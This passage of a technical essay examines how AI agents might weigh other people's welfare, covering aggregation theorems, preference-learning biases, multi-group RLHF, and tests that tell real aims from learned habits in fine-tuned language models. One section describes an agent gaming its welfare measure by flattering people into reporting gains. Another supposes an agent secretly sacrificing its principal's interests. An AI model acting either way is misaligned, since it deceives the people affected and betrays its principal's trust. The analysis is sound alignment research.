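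Social-dilemma experiments with language models mostly involve the other player in a game. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) assigns models an SVO and records how often they choose to end a two-player game at each of six decision points. This conditions the models on an orientation rather than rewarding them for someone's welfare. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) does train models, on two-player dilemmas played over several steps, using Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that accounts for the other player's learning. A simpler learner that trained against the resulting model did not exploit it. Cooperation of this kind depends on the other player's ability to respond, so it wouldn't protect an animal or a bystander.

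Anthropic takes a broader approach in its constitution for Claude. It wants the model to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it talks to, and to consider non-human beings whose interests matter morally. As with universalising, Anthropic gives no numerical weight for others' welfare. Researchers would have to estimate that weight from the model's choices, for instance by varying how much a request would hurt someone outside the conversation.

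### Gaming the estimate

The agent maximises an estimate of people's welfare, which is not the same as their welfare. Suppose the designer measures $v$ by asking the neighbours how satisfied they are. Plan H flatters them into reporting a gain of 8 without changing their welfare, and it gives the principal 7. Its score is $7 + 8w$, which beats plan B once $w$ exceeds 1/8 and beats plan C at every weight. Raising $w$ therefore favours H, so putting more weight on measured welfare leads the agent to help the neighbours less.

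One reply is to use several estimates and score each plan by the lowest. If a second estimate shows no gain from H and both agree on C, then at $w = 0.5$ H scores 7 and C scores 8.5. *Be Considerate* contains a worst-case reward of this kind, intended to avoid rare disasters. Using the lowest estimate fails if all the estimates share the same flaw. A harm penalty is harder to game by inflating measured gains, because it gives no credit for them. With that penalty the agent would choose B, but the penalty would still reward an agent for hiding harm.

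### Helping people who did not ask

An agent that acts on its own estimate of people's welfare may override what they want for themselves. The agent that built the fence didn't consult agent 3, and an agent that thinks sushi is bad for the diner might take it away to help them. Better inference helps only partly, because people sometimes want to make a choice themselves even when someone else would choose better.

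Valuing what people are able to do may be safer than valuing the outcomes they reach. *Be Considerate* proposes a version in which the agent tries to leave others still able to use their skills. Its review of related work also describes a 2020 study in which Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's "empowerment", a measure of how much control the person has over what happens next. In some cases this worked better than inferring the person's goal and helping with it.

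This reply has limits too. More options are not always better for a person. For example, a man trying to stop smoking may want his cigarettes locked away. And if the agent increases everyone's abilities, it also increases some people's ability to hurt others. The designer then has to decide which abilities are worth protecting, which requires much of the judgement about welfare that she hoped to avoid.

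### Loyalty to the principal

A principal may reasonably object to an agent that gives strangers' welfare the same weight as his own, as the hungry owner of Russell's robot would. A second worry, from the experiments with guilty agents, is that an agent that cares about everyone may lose to agents that don't, in which case the principal's sacrifice benefits whoever is most selfish.

The objection is strong against equal weights but much weaker against small ones. In the box-making world, a weight of 0.02 was enough for the agent to return the key, which took one point from its principal and saved somebody else 90. Few principals could object to that trade. Any weight from 0.02 to 1 produced the same behaviour, so equal weighting added no benefit. A small weight isn't enough in the three-plans example, where the agent helps the neighbours only if the weight is above 0.4.

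Human professions suggest a division of labour, as when a lawyer argues for one side but may not lie to the court. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Such an agent refuses plan A but may stop at plan B. This is acceptable if the neighbours have a capable agent of their own to bargain for plan C. If they don't, or if those affected are animals, nobody in the negotiation argues for the five units they would have gained.

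A designer who does want the agent to go on to C should tell the principal how much weight it gives to other people's welfare, so that he can decide whether to employ it on those terms. An agent that gave up his payoff for others without telling him would betray him even if it weighed everyone's welfare correctly, and once he found out he would probably replace it with one that picks A.

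## Setting the weights between people

An agent whose objective includes everyone's welfare still needs a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose three people share an agent, and its designer has already decided whose welfare counts and removed any spite. The agent must choose between two plans. Plan X gives them welfare levels of 9, 9 and 1, and plan Y gives them 6, 6 and 5.

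A welfare function turns several people's welfare levels into one score. The sum ranks plan X first, by 19 to 17. The minimum, which is the welfare of the worst-off person, ranks plan Y first, by 5 to 1, and so does the product, by 180 to 81. All three functions are impartial in the sense that swapping two people's payoffs never changes a plan's score, so the designer can't use impartiality alone to decide which plan the agent should choose.

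A second problem with the payoffs is that nobody has shown that one point represents the same amount of welfare for all three people. The table shows each plan's score, with X first, when we measure the third person's welfare differently.

| Welfare function | As given | Third person's payoffs doubled | Six added to the third person's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 to 17: X | 20 to 22: Y | 25 to 23: X |
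| Minimum | 1 to 5: Y | 2 to 6: Y | 7 to 6: X |
| Product | 81 to 180: Y | 162 to 360: Y | 567 to 396: X |

Doubling the third person's payoffs has the same effect on the sum as doubling her weight, and any weight above 1.5 makes Y the better plan. The product's ranking survives because doubling her payoffs doubles the product for both plans. But the product depends on where each person's zero lies, which makes no difference to the sum. The minimum requires both the units and the zeros to match. (It too switches to X if somebody multiplies the third person's payoffs by more than six.)

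### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that Harsanyi (1955) published in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Pivato's restatement, *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, starts from a set of alternatives and all the lotteries over them, where a lottery gives each alternative some probability. Each person ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function $U_i$. The theorem assumes that the agent ranks lotteries in this way too, and that it prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone does. If there is at least one such unanimous preference, the agent's utility must be, up to an added constant,

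$$W = \sum_i a_i U_i$$

where no weight $a_i$ is negative and at least one is positive.

A coin toss shows why the minimum breaks these assumptions. Suppose one option gives two people 4 each, and the other is a fair coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Each person expects 5 from the coin and would rather have it. An agent that maximises the expected minimum scores the coin at 1 and the sure option at 4, so it picks the one that both people like less. The product leads to the same choice, by 16 to 9. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes this the main case for adding, since the post warns that any other method can lead an AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.)

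A defender of the minimum can instead apply it to each person's expected welfare. The coin toss then scores 5, so the agent chooses it. But this agent is indifferent between (9, 1) and (1, 9), which both score 1, and still prefers a coin toss to either. No agent that maximises expected utility can have those preferences. Many people would call the toss fair and reject the theorem's assumption about the agent. However, once the coin has landed on (9, 1), the agent has the same reason to toss it again.

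Even if all its assumptions are accepted, the theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. The third person's weight could be zero. The weight could also be tiny for a "utility monster", an imaginary person who gets so much out of every resource that maximising an unweighted sum of utilities would give him everything. The theorem therefore doesn't require giving the monster a weight of 1, although the post presents it as a reason to accept adding utilities despite such monsters. Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much factual information is available about the individuals.

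Equal weights don't help until people's welfare is put on a shared scale, as candidate objectives must be. A common convention scores each person's worst available option 0 and their best 1. When only X and Y are available, this amounts to a majority vote, which X wins by 2 to 1. If the agent can also do nothing, that option scores 0 for everyone, and the totals become 2.2 for X and 2.33 for Y. Adding an option that all three people rank last has changed the choice from X to Y.

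Economists have disagreed about whether a better scale exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks alternatives by how good they are for society may need comparable measures of welfare, while Kenneth Arrow rejected such comparisons. Harsanyi's second argument, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls the impartial-observer theorem, does yield equal weights. In this argument, an observer has an equal chance of being each person, much like the fair lottery over roles in universalising. The observer still has to judge how being the first person with 9 compares with being the third with 5, so the argument yields equal weights only if the observer can already compare people's welfare.

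### What pooled comparisons do

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons also set weights between those people, usually without meaning to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which weights. They call anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", and who the rater is counts as hidden context whenever developers pool the data anonymously. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks each option $a$ by its Borda count, named after a voting rule:

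$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, and the probability is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$. They also show that this equals the option's percentile in each rater's ranking, averaged over raters. Ordinary preference training therefore does put people on a common scale, which measures how many options each person ranks below a given option but not how strongly they prefer it.

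Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit from boredom when they see the information, and the other 20% gain 20 units because it tells them how they can afford to study. Showing it then gains users an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. The difference in scores would be the same if the low-income students gained 2,000 units.

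The company could change the result by changing whom it asks. If 60% of the raters came from low-income families, the chatbot would learn to mention the grant. Similarly, the third person in our example can get plan Y by answering more than twice as many comparisons as each of the others. Whoever recruits the raters therefore chooses the weights, even if recruitment looks like a practical matter of who is available.

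The ranking also depends on which options are compared. If we add two more plans, one giving the three people 5, 5 and 4 and the other 4, 4 and 3, everyone ranks both below Y, but the third person ranks both above X. The shares of comparisons each plan wins then add up to 2 for X and 7/3 for Y, so Y moves into first place although two of the three people still prefer X to Y. The first person can put X back in first place by falsely claiming to prefer both new plans to Y, which lowers Y's total to 5/3. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule creates this incentive to misreport.

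Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference training ranks options by average utility if the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because people differ far more about the grant than about most other content. If the information were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 20, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, yet every rater would give exactly the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are.

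Asking for numerical ratings would in principle solve this, since a model fitted to people's utilities by least squares converges on the average. But raters would have to use the scale in the same way, and anyone who exaggerated would gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda's rule limits that danger because it counts how people rank the options and not how strongly they prefer them, which is also why the low-income students lose out under it.

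They propose a model that at least detects disagreement, by estimating a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons collected by Anthropic, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Another version of the new model, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, reduced this to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The college company could use such a model to detect that its users disagree about the grant, but not to establish from comparisons how much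 more the minority has at stake.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats the Borda result as one example of how a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, can work as a voting rule even when its designers intend to be neutral. The alternatives below make the rule explicit, so that people can argue about it.

### A reward model for each group

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which keeps groups of raters apart instead of pooling them. The program starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their comparisons, refits the models and repeats. It then trains the policy π for whichever group is doing worst:

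$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_g\right]$$

where $r_g$ is the reward model of group $g$. They reported that minority groups' win rates rose by more than 33% compared with ordinary training, without a loss for the majority.

In our example, the first two people form one group and the third person forms another, so the agent picks Y. The size of a group no longer matters, so even one low-income student in a hundred could be enough for the program to show the grant information, provided it recognised that student as a separate group. Otherwise, it would average that student's answers with everyone else's.

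This method needs the reward models to have comparable zero points, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 10 to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change the choices it predicts. But adding 10 to the third person's scores makes the first group the worst off under both plans, so the agent switches to X. The designer can instead measure each group's gain over a shared starting point, such as the model's behaviour before training, but she then has to defend that starting point as fair. The units also have to match, and a group whose raters answer more consistently tends to get a reward model with larger differences between options.

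Max-min also rules out some trades that nearly everyone would accept. It ranks (5, 5, 5) above (9, 9, 4.9), even though the second option gives two people four more units each and the third person only a tenth of a unit less. The product ranks the second option far higher, at about 397 to 125, and still chooses Y over X. A designer who wants to favour the worst off without ranking options by their welfare alone may prefer the product.

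### Welfare functions over time

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each person and leaves the choice of welfare function open. With a weighted sum, the agent can add up the weighted rewards at each step and learn as usual. Other functions are harder to optimise because fairness depends on each person's total reward over time.

Suppose an agent can help one of two people each day for ten days, and each day of help is worth 1. If its score each day is the product of the two people's rewards, it gets zero whatever it does and learns nothing. The product of the ten-day totals is highest at 5 × 5 = 25, and the agent must remember whom it has helped to reach that. If it tosses a coin each day to choose whom to help, each person expects five days of help, but the expected product is only 22.5 because the totals are usually unequal.

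Fan and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 using the geometric mean of people's total rewards, which ranks totals in the same order as the product. They proved that even finding an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable in general. They also modified Q-learning to choose actions based partly on the rewards collected so far, and found that it achieved a higher geometric mean than methods based on weighted sums. The agent's past choices therefore change the weights it gives people now. After three days of helping one person, it has a reason to help the other, even though neither person's needs have changed.

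### Learning a society's value systems

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) look for a small number of value systems that describe a population, rather than merging everyone's preferences into one score. They assume that people largely agree about what a value such as safety means in practice but differ in how much it matters to them.

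Each person compares pairs of recorded behaviours, saying which serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The program uses the answers about each value to learn one reward function per value, shared by everybody. It uses the overall preferences to learn several sets of weights on those values, and assigns each person to the set that best predicts their preferences. It then alternates between revising the assignments and refitting the rewards and weights. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that takes a set of weights as input. People also compare examples of that policy's behaviour, so that the learned rewards are also accurate in situations the policy brings about.

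Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people in two small worlds. In the first, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the second, 28 agents weighed arriving by car against safety and comfort. The figures below are the share of the agents' overall preferences that each method predicted correctly on new comparisons.

| Method | Firefighters | Car |
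|---|---|---|
| Clustering without feedback on the policy's behaviour | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| An existing method with evenly spaced weights | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| The new method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method grouped the firefighters into four or five clusters, close to the five value systems in the simulation. Only 47.1% of the firefighter clusters had weights that led to a Pareto-optimal policy, though most of the others came close. Some clusters with different values led to the same behaviour. No human raters took part, so these results don't show whether real people agree enough about what the values mean.

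Clustering works well when each person can have their own version of an agent. When one plan affects everybody, somebody still has to choose between the clusters. Here the program would only show that two people want X and one wants Y, which the designer already knew. Scoring a set of clusters also involves weights, because the program averages accuracy over people. If one person in a hundred has unusual values and the nearest cluster gets half of their preferences wrong, the average falls by only 0.5 percentage points, so giving that person their own cluster would barely improve the score.

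### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's weights stay fixed over time, and his theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of each choice. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found that without this assumption the weights have to change over time. He was thinking of cases such as two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build their own, where a better deal for both sides makes sharing more likely. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with an example about cake.

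Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives Alice everything when the cake is red and Bob everything when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

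No agent with fixed weights can carry out this policy. With equal weights it splits the cake whatever the colour, and with weights unequal enough to give one person everything, it does so for both colours. Critch's theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal agent does instead, when each person judges its policy by their own beliefs. At every step it picks the action that maximises

$$w_1 P_1(o)\, \mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2 P_2(o)\, \mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

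where $P_j(o)$ is the probability that person $j$'s beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given its actions, and $\mathbb{E}_j$ is an expectation under those beliefs. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. Alice's weight is now nine times Bob's, or 0.9 to 0.1. Giving her the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so she gets it all.

The calculation has the same form as a value learner's update over candidate objectives, but here what Alice and Bob want is already known. Alice's welfare gains weight because her forecast was right. This effect compounds, so if they disagree in this way about ten cakes in a row and Alice is right about seven, the weights end up at 9⁴ to one in her favour, or about 6,600 to one.

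This is hard to reconcile with impartiality. People who predict badly are often those with the least education or access to information, and a wrong forecast doesn't make someone's hunger matter less. Animals and small children make no forecasts, so they can't earn any weight this way. The obvious reply is that Alice and Bob agreed to the policy in advance, and each expected to benefit from it.

But they thought so only because they disagreed about the chance of a red cake. Whatever the true chance, the bet gives the two of them 30 in total, while splitting gives them 40. At even odds each gets 15 on average from the bet, and at any odds at least one of them does worse on average than under the split. A designer who cares about how people actually fare, not only about what they expect, has good reason to refuse to build the bet into the agent, even though both of them ask for it.

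The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch notes that this is unrealistic when one of them has seen evidence that the other hasn't, because they could trade information instead of betting. If they come to share beliefs, the weights stop changing and Harsanyi's formula applies again. Pareto optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch acknowledges that a robot that gives Alice every cake satisfies it, and he leaves the choice of starting weights to bargaining.

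### Voting between moral theories

People also disagree about which moral theory should set the weights, and moral theories may have no common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent that assigns each of several theories a credence, the probability that the theory is right. The simplest method multiplies each theory's scores by its credence and adds up the results, so the total depends on the units each theory uses for its scores.

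Two theories score the original three plans, A (10, −6), B (8, 0) and C (6, 5), differently. Under the first, an agent owes everything to its principal, so the plans score 10, 8 and 6. Under the second, which is utilitarian, they score 4, 8 and 11. With equal credence in both theories, C has the highest total, but multiplying the first theory's scores by ten puts A first.

Ecoffet and Lehman propose "proportional say", the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units. They tried two versions in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems, which are dilemmas about whether to harm one person to save several others.

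In Nash voting, the program trains a separate sub-agent for each theory and gives each one the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions. It scales the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. The sub-agents learn to vote tactically, which causes two problems. A sub-agent has no reason to save its budget when little is at stake, so raising the stakes for one theory may not raise its influence. And a compromise that is not the top choice under any theory may get no votes. With the three plans, one sub-agent would back A and the other C, and B could lose even though it is the best compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that the votes often failed to reach a stable equilibrium.

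Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly. It subtracts each theory's average score $\mu_i$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and picks the action $a$ with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\, \frac{Q_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the credence and $Q_i(a)$ is the theory's Q-value for the action, given how the agent will behave afterwards. In longer tasks, $\sigma_i$ reflects how much the theory's scores vary across the situations the agent meets. For the three plans, the agent picks B if its credence in the first theory is between about 46% and 53%, whatever units either theory uses.

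The weakness is that options nobody would choose can affect the outcome. Plan E, from the discussion of spite, gives the principal 9 and the neighbours −12. Its utilitarian score is −3, so adding it nearly doubles the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores, and the differences between the scores for A, B and C count for less. With equal credence in each theory, the agent then switches from B to A. Arrow proved that with at least three options, any deterministic voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let a single voter decide everything, so some fault of this kind is unavoidable. Ecoffet and Lehman found Nash voting less vulnerable to added options, but they suspect that it can violate unanimous preferences.

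Someone still has to supply the credences, which Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking from the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected. Using variance voting for people instead of theories would spare the designer from comparing their welfare, but it can ignore how much each person stands to lose. With only plans X and Y available, it gives each person an equal vote and picks X, whether the third person would lose four units or four hundred. That may be acceptable for moral theories, because nobody knows how to compare the stakes under utilitarianism with those under a duty of loyalty. But the designer can often find out how much is at stake for each person. The college company could ask its users what their families earn, and give more weight to those who can't afford to study without the grant.

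## Testing whether the aim has changed or only the behaviour

A designer can observe only what the trained agent does, whatever weights she chooses. If it cooperates in every game she tries, it may be valuing the other player's payoff, evaluating what would happen if everyone did the same, avoiding a penalty, or just picking the option that training usually rewarded. These four kinds of agent would act differently in situations she hasn't tried, so she needs tests that distinguish them before anyone relies on the agent.

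### Four agents that all cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two cooperators get 65 each, two defectors get 25 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. Suppose the agent knows that the other player will cooperate, and it may not randomise. Defecting would then gain the agent 25 points and lose the other player 55. An agent that always picks the option labelled 1 cooperates because that option happens to be cooperation. An agent penalised 30 points for defecting against a cooperator also cooperates, because the penalty exceeds the gain. So does an agent with a welfare weight of 0.5, which counts the other player's loss as 27.5. A universaliser with κ = 0.5 cooperates too, because it scores cooperating at 65 and defecting at 57.5.

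| What the tester changes | Fixed habit | Penalised | Welfare-weighted | Universalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A lone defector gets 100, not 90 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| A lone cooperator gets 20, not 10 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Two defectors get 60 each, not 25 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
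| The other player will defect | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The two options swap labels | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The agent can give up 5 so that the other gains 15, and a coin decides who is the giver | Unclear | Keeps the 5 | Gives | Gives |
| The same offer, but the agent is always the giver | Unclear | Keeps the 5 | Gives | Keeps the 5 |

The three payoff changes together distinguish all four agents. The first makes defecting worth 35 points, which is more than both the penalty and the welfare-weighted agent's 27.5. The second reduces the other player's loss to 45, which matters only to an agent that values that player's payoff. The third changes an outcome that can't occur, because the other player is going to cooperate. Only the universaliser takes it into account, and it now scores defecting at 75.

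In practice, a tester doesn't know the weights in advance, so she has to raise each payoff gradually and record where the agent switches. With a welfare weight of 0.9, the agent wouldn't switch at the first two changes, and would seem to act from habit until the payoff rose further. The form of the penalty also matters. If the agent loses half a point per unit of harm instead of a flat 30, it responds to those two changes exactly as the welfare-weighted agent does. The tester can then distinguish the two by how they respond to the offer to help, where no rule is at stake.

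A tester can identify the penalised agent by changing what it expects others to do, because its rule protects only cooperators. To separate the other two aims, the tester can use the earlier project that fails unless everyone pays. In that project, an agent that expects nobody else to pay will itself pay only if it universalises.

The last row works only if the universaliser treats its role as fixed. If its designer taught it to imagine a fair lottery over roles anyway, it gives in both versions. A stricter test changes what the agent must do in one role and looks for an effect in the other. In an ultimatum game, suppose the proposer can offer 50–50 or keep 80 and offer 20, and a refusal leaves both players with 10. The tester then forces the agent to refuse unequal offers whenever it is the responder. If everyone followed the agent's strategy, an unequal offer would now leave each player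 with 10, while an equal split would give each 50. This gives a universaliser a new reason to offer the equal split. A welfare-weighted agent's offer depends on whether the other player will refuse, so forcing the agent itself to refuse as responder doesn't affect what it offers.

An agent with a stable aim may change its choice in several of these tests, but the weight that explains its choices should stay the same.

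### Estimating the weights from choices

Choices are noisy, so researchers usually estimate the weights with a logit model, which has the same form as Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-s\,[U(\text{cooperate}) - U(\text{defect})]\right)}$$

Here $s$ measures how closely the agent's choices follow its utilities. For the universaliser in the starting game, the difference in utility is $65\kappa - 25$. If it cooperates 82% of the time, $s(65\kappa - 25)$ must be about 1.5, the logarithm of the odds. That could mean κ = 0.4 with $s$ = 1.5, or κ = 1 with $s$ = 0.0375, so one game is not enough to determine both κ and $s$. When two defectors get 60 each, the difference becomes $30\kappa - 25$. If the agent cooperates 12% of the time there, $s(30\kappa - 25)$ must be about −2, and only κ = 0.5 with $s$ = 0.2 fits both games. When there are more data than unknowns,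 a program looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

Van Leeuwen, Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, used this method on people. Each subject made decisions in both roles of 18 games and stated what they expected others to do. The model adds κ to Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being behind (α) and ahead (β). Setting α equal to −β turns the two penalties into an ordinary welfare weight, so one model covers altruism, envy, dislike of inequality and universalising. In the version published under the same title, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) found that two or three types describe the subjects well, and that all the types show a Kantian concern.

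Simpler experiments can't distinguish these motives. In a dictator game, only one person chooses, so an altruist and a universaliser with the same weight give the same amount, as they did with the rich person's gift to the poor one. This is also why both agents accepted the offer in the table when a coin decided the roles.

Even a rich set of games fails if the agent expects the other player to do whatever it does. Replacing the other's strategy $y$ with the agent's own strategy $x$ gives

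$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, x) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x) = \pi(x, x)$$

and κ disappears. In the starting game, such an agent scores cooperating at 65 and defecting at 25 even if κ is zero. Every value of κ then fits the data equally well, however many choices the tester records. This is the extreme case of the difficulty that Lu and colleagues raised about their fitted κ of 0.41.

This problem arises only when the agent expects the other player's move to change with its own. If the agent is confident that the other player will cooperate regardless, the comparison in the first half of the formula is between 65 and 90, and κ matters again. A tester should therefore fix the opponent's move beforehand, tell the agent that she has done so, and ask what move it expects. A copy of the agent is the worst opponent for this test, because the agent would be right to expect the copy to make the same move.

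Imagined role reversals cause a similar error. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) estimates β and κ partly from decisions in known roles, on the assumption that κ has no influence there. If people in a known role still partly imagine being in the other role, some of their Kantian concern is counted as dislike of being ahead, which makes the estimate of β too high and that of κ too low. An AI agent whose designer had fixed the role lottery at one half would produce the same error.

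### One language model, three rewards

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) comes closest to comparing these aims directly. The researchers trained copies of Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google, on the same repeated prisoner's dilemma with different rewards. In the game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. The prompt listed these payoffs and each player's previous move, but called the options "action1" and "action2" and never named the game.

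One version received its own game payoff as reward. A second received −3 if it defected after the opponent cooperated, and zero for every other permitted move. A third received the sum of both players' payoffs. A fourth received its own game payoff, with the same 3-point penalty for defecting after the opponent cooperated. All of them lost 6 points for any output other than the two permitted labels. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with five runs per condition. The main opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. In other runs, the opponent was a second model in training, or a program that moved at random, always cooperated or always defected.

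| Reward | What the model learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | To defect nearly all the time |
| Penalty for betraying a cooperator | Almost never to betray a cooperator, and to cooperate in general |
| Sum of payoffs | Mutual cooperation |
| Own payoff minus the penalty | To defect in about half of its moves, but not against a cooperator |

The results were similar when two models trained against each other, except that the versions with the last two rewards defected slightly more often.

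The penalised model's general cooperation is surprising, because its rule permits defecting against a defector. The training setup could explain this without any broader goodwill. An agent that always cooperates never incurs the penalty, and against tit-for-tat it soon meets only cooperation, so it gets little practice at responding to defection. The later tests support this explanation. When the trained model faced an opponent that moved at random, it mostly defected after a defection, as the penalised agent does in the table above.

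The selfish version doesn't behave quite as its reward suggests either. Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector earns 1 point a round and a constant cooperator earns 3, so a selfish agent that planned ahead would have cooperated. The model seems to have learned from the immediate payoff of each move.

Tennant and colleagues then tried the models on four games they had not trained on, with the actions relabelled "action3" and "action4". Each trained model played ten episodes of five moves per game against a random opponent. The penalised model kept to its norm almost perfectly in every game. The model trained on the sum of payoffs almost always cooperated, whatever the payoffs. In their conference slides, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) conclude that norm-based policies generalise better than utilitarian ones.

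The payoffs suggest a further reading. The table gives the average total for both players when the opponent moves at random.

| Game | If the model cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (used in training) | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 |

In the first four games, a habit of cooperating does as well as concern for the total. Only the last game distinguishes the two, because there two defectors get 4 each and two cooperators get 1 each. The model kept cooperating in that game. It had little chance to learn otherwise, because in the training game cooperating raises the sum by exactly 2 points whatever the opponent does, which made the reward for caring about the total indistinguishable from a reward for always cooperating.

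The comparison with the penalised model is therefore uneven. Its norm refers only to the opponent's last move, so it could transfer even if the model ignored the payoffs. In defective coordination, following the norm even stops both players from getting the better outcome. The model trained on the sum obeyed the norm just as well as the penalised one, since always cooperating satisfies it.

Swapping the labels, so that "action1" meant defect and "action2" meant cooperate, was more revealing. The selfishly trained model then looked very moral and the morally trained ones looked worse, because each kept choosing its usual label. Reversing the order of the payoff table's rows and columns had a similar effect, even with new labels. The models' habits also carried over to prompts without payoffs. When asked to pick an action in an unspecified "game", the penalised model usually chose "action3",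 possibly because it associated the label with cooperation, or just because that label came first in numerical order.

The models behaved much as before when the payoffs appeared in sentences instead of a table. When the prompt asked whether to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to do it alone, their choices came closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction of their training. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, had warned that fine-tuning may only create a "safety wrapper" around a model. In these tests, what the models learned was partly a preference for certain labels and positions.

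A reward for others' welfare might still produce concern for them. Training on one game doesn't push a two-billion-parameter model to learn more than that game requires, and a larger model might learn something more general. The slides propose training on more varied games and prompts, which would at least stop rewarding the habit. A designer could start with games in which cooperation sometimes lowers the total.

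### What an average can hide

The tests so far compare situations, but the same agent can also behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose one agent harms one person in each of ten runs, and another harms ten people in one run and nobody in the other nine. An evaluation that reports only the average, one person harmed per run, can't distinguish them. It also can't detect that a mixed plan harms the neighbours in 5 runs out of 11.

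Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources and fight. In one of their three dilemmas, killing a harmless creature counted as a violation. Creatures are an easy source of food, but agents can farm instead without committing a violation. An agent with no moral term killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes and earned 37.1 points on average.

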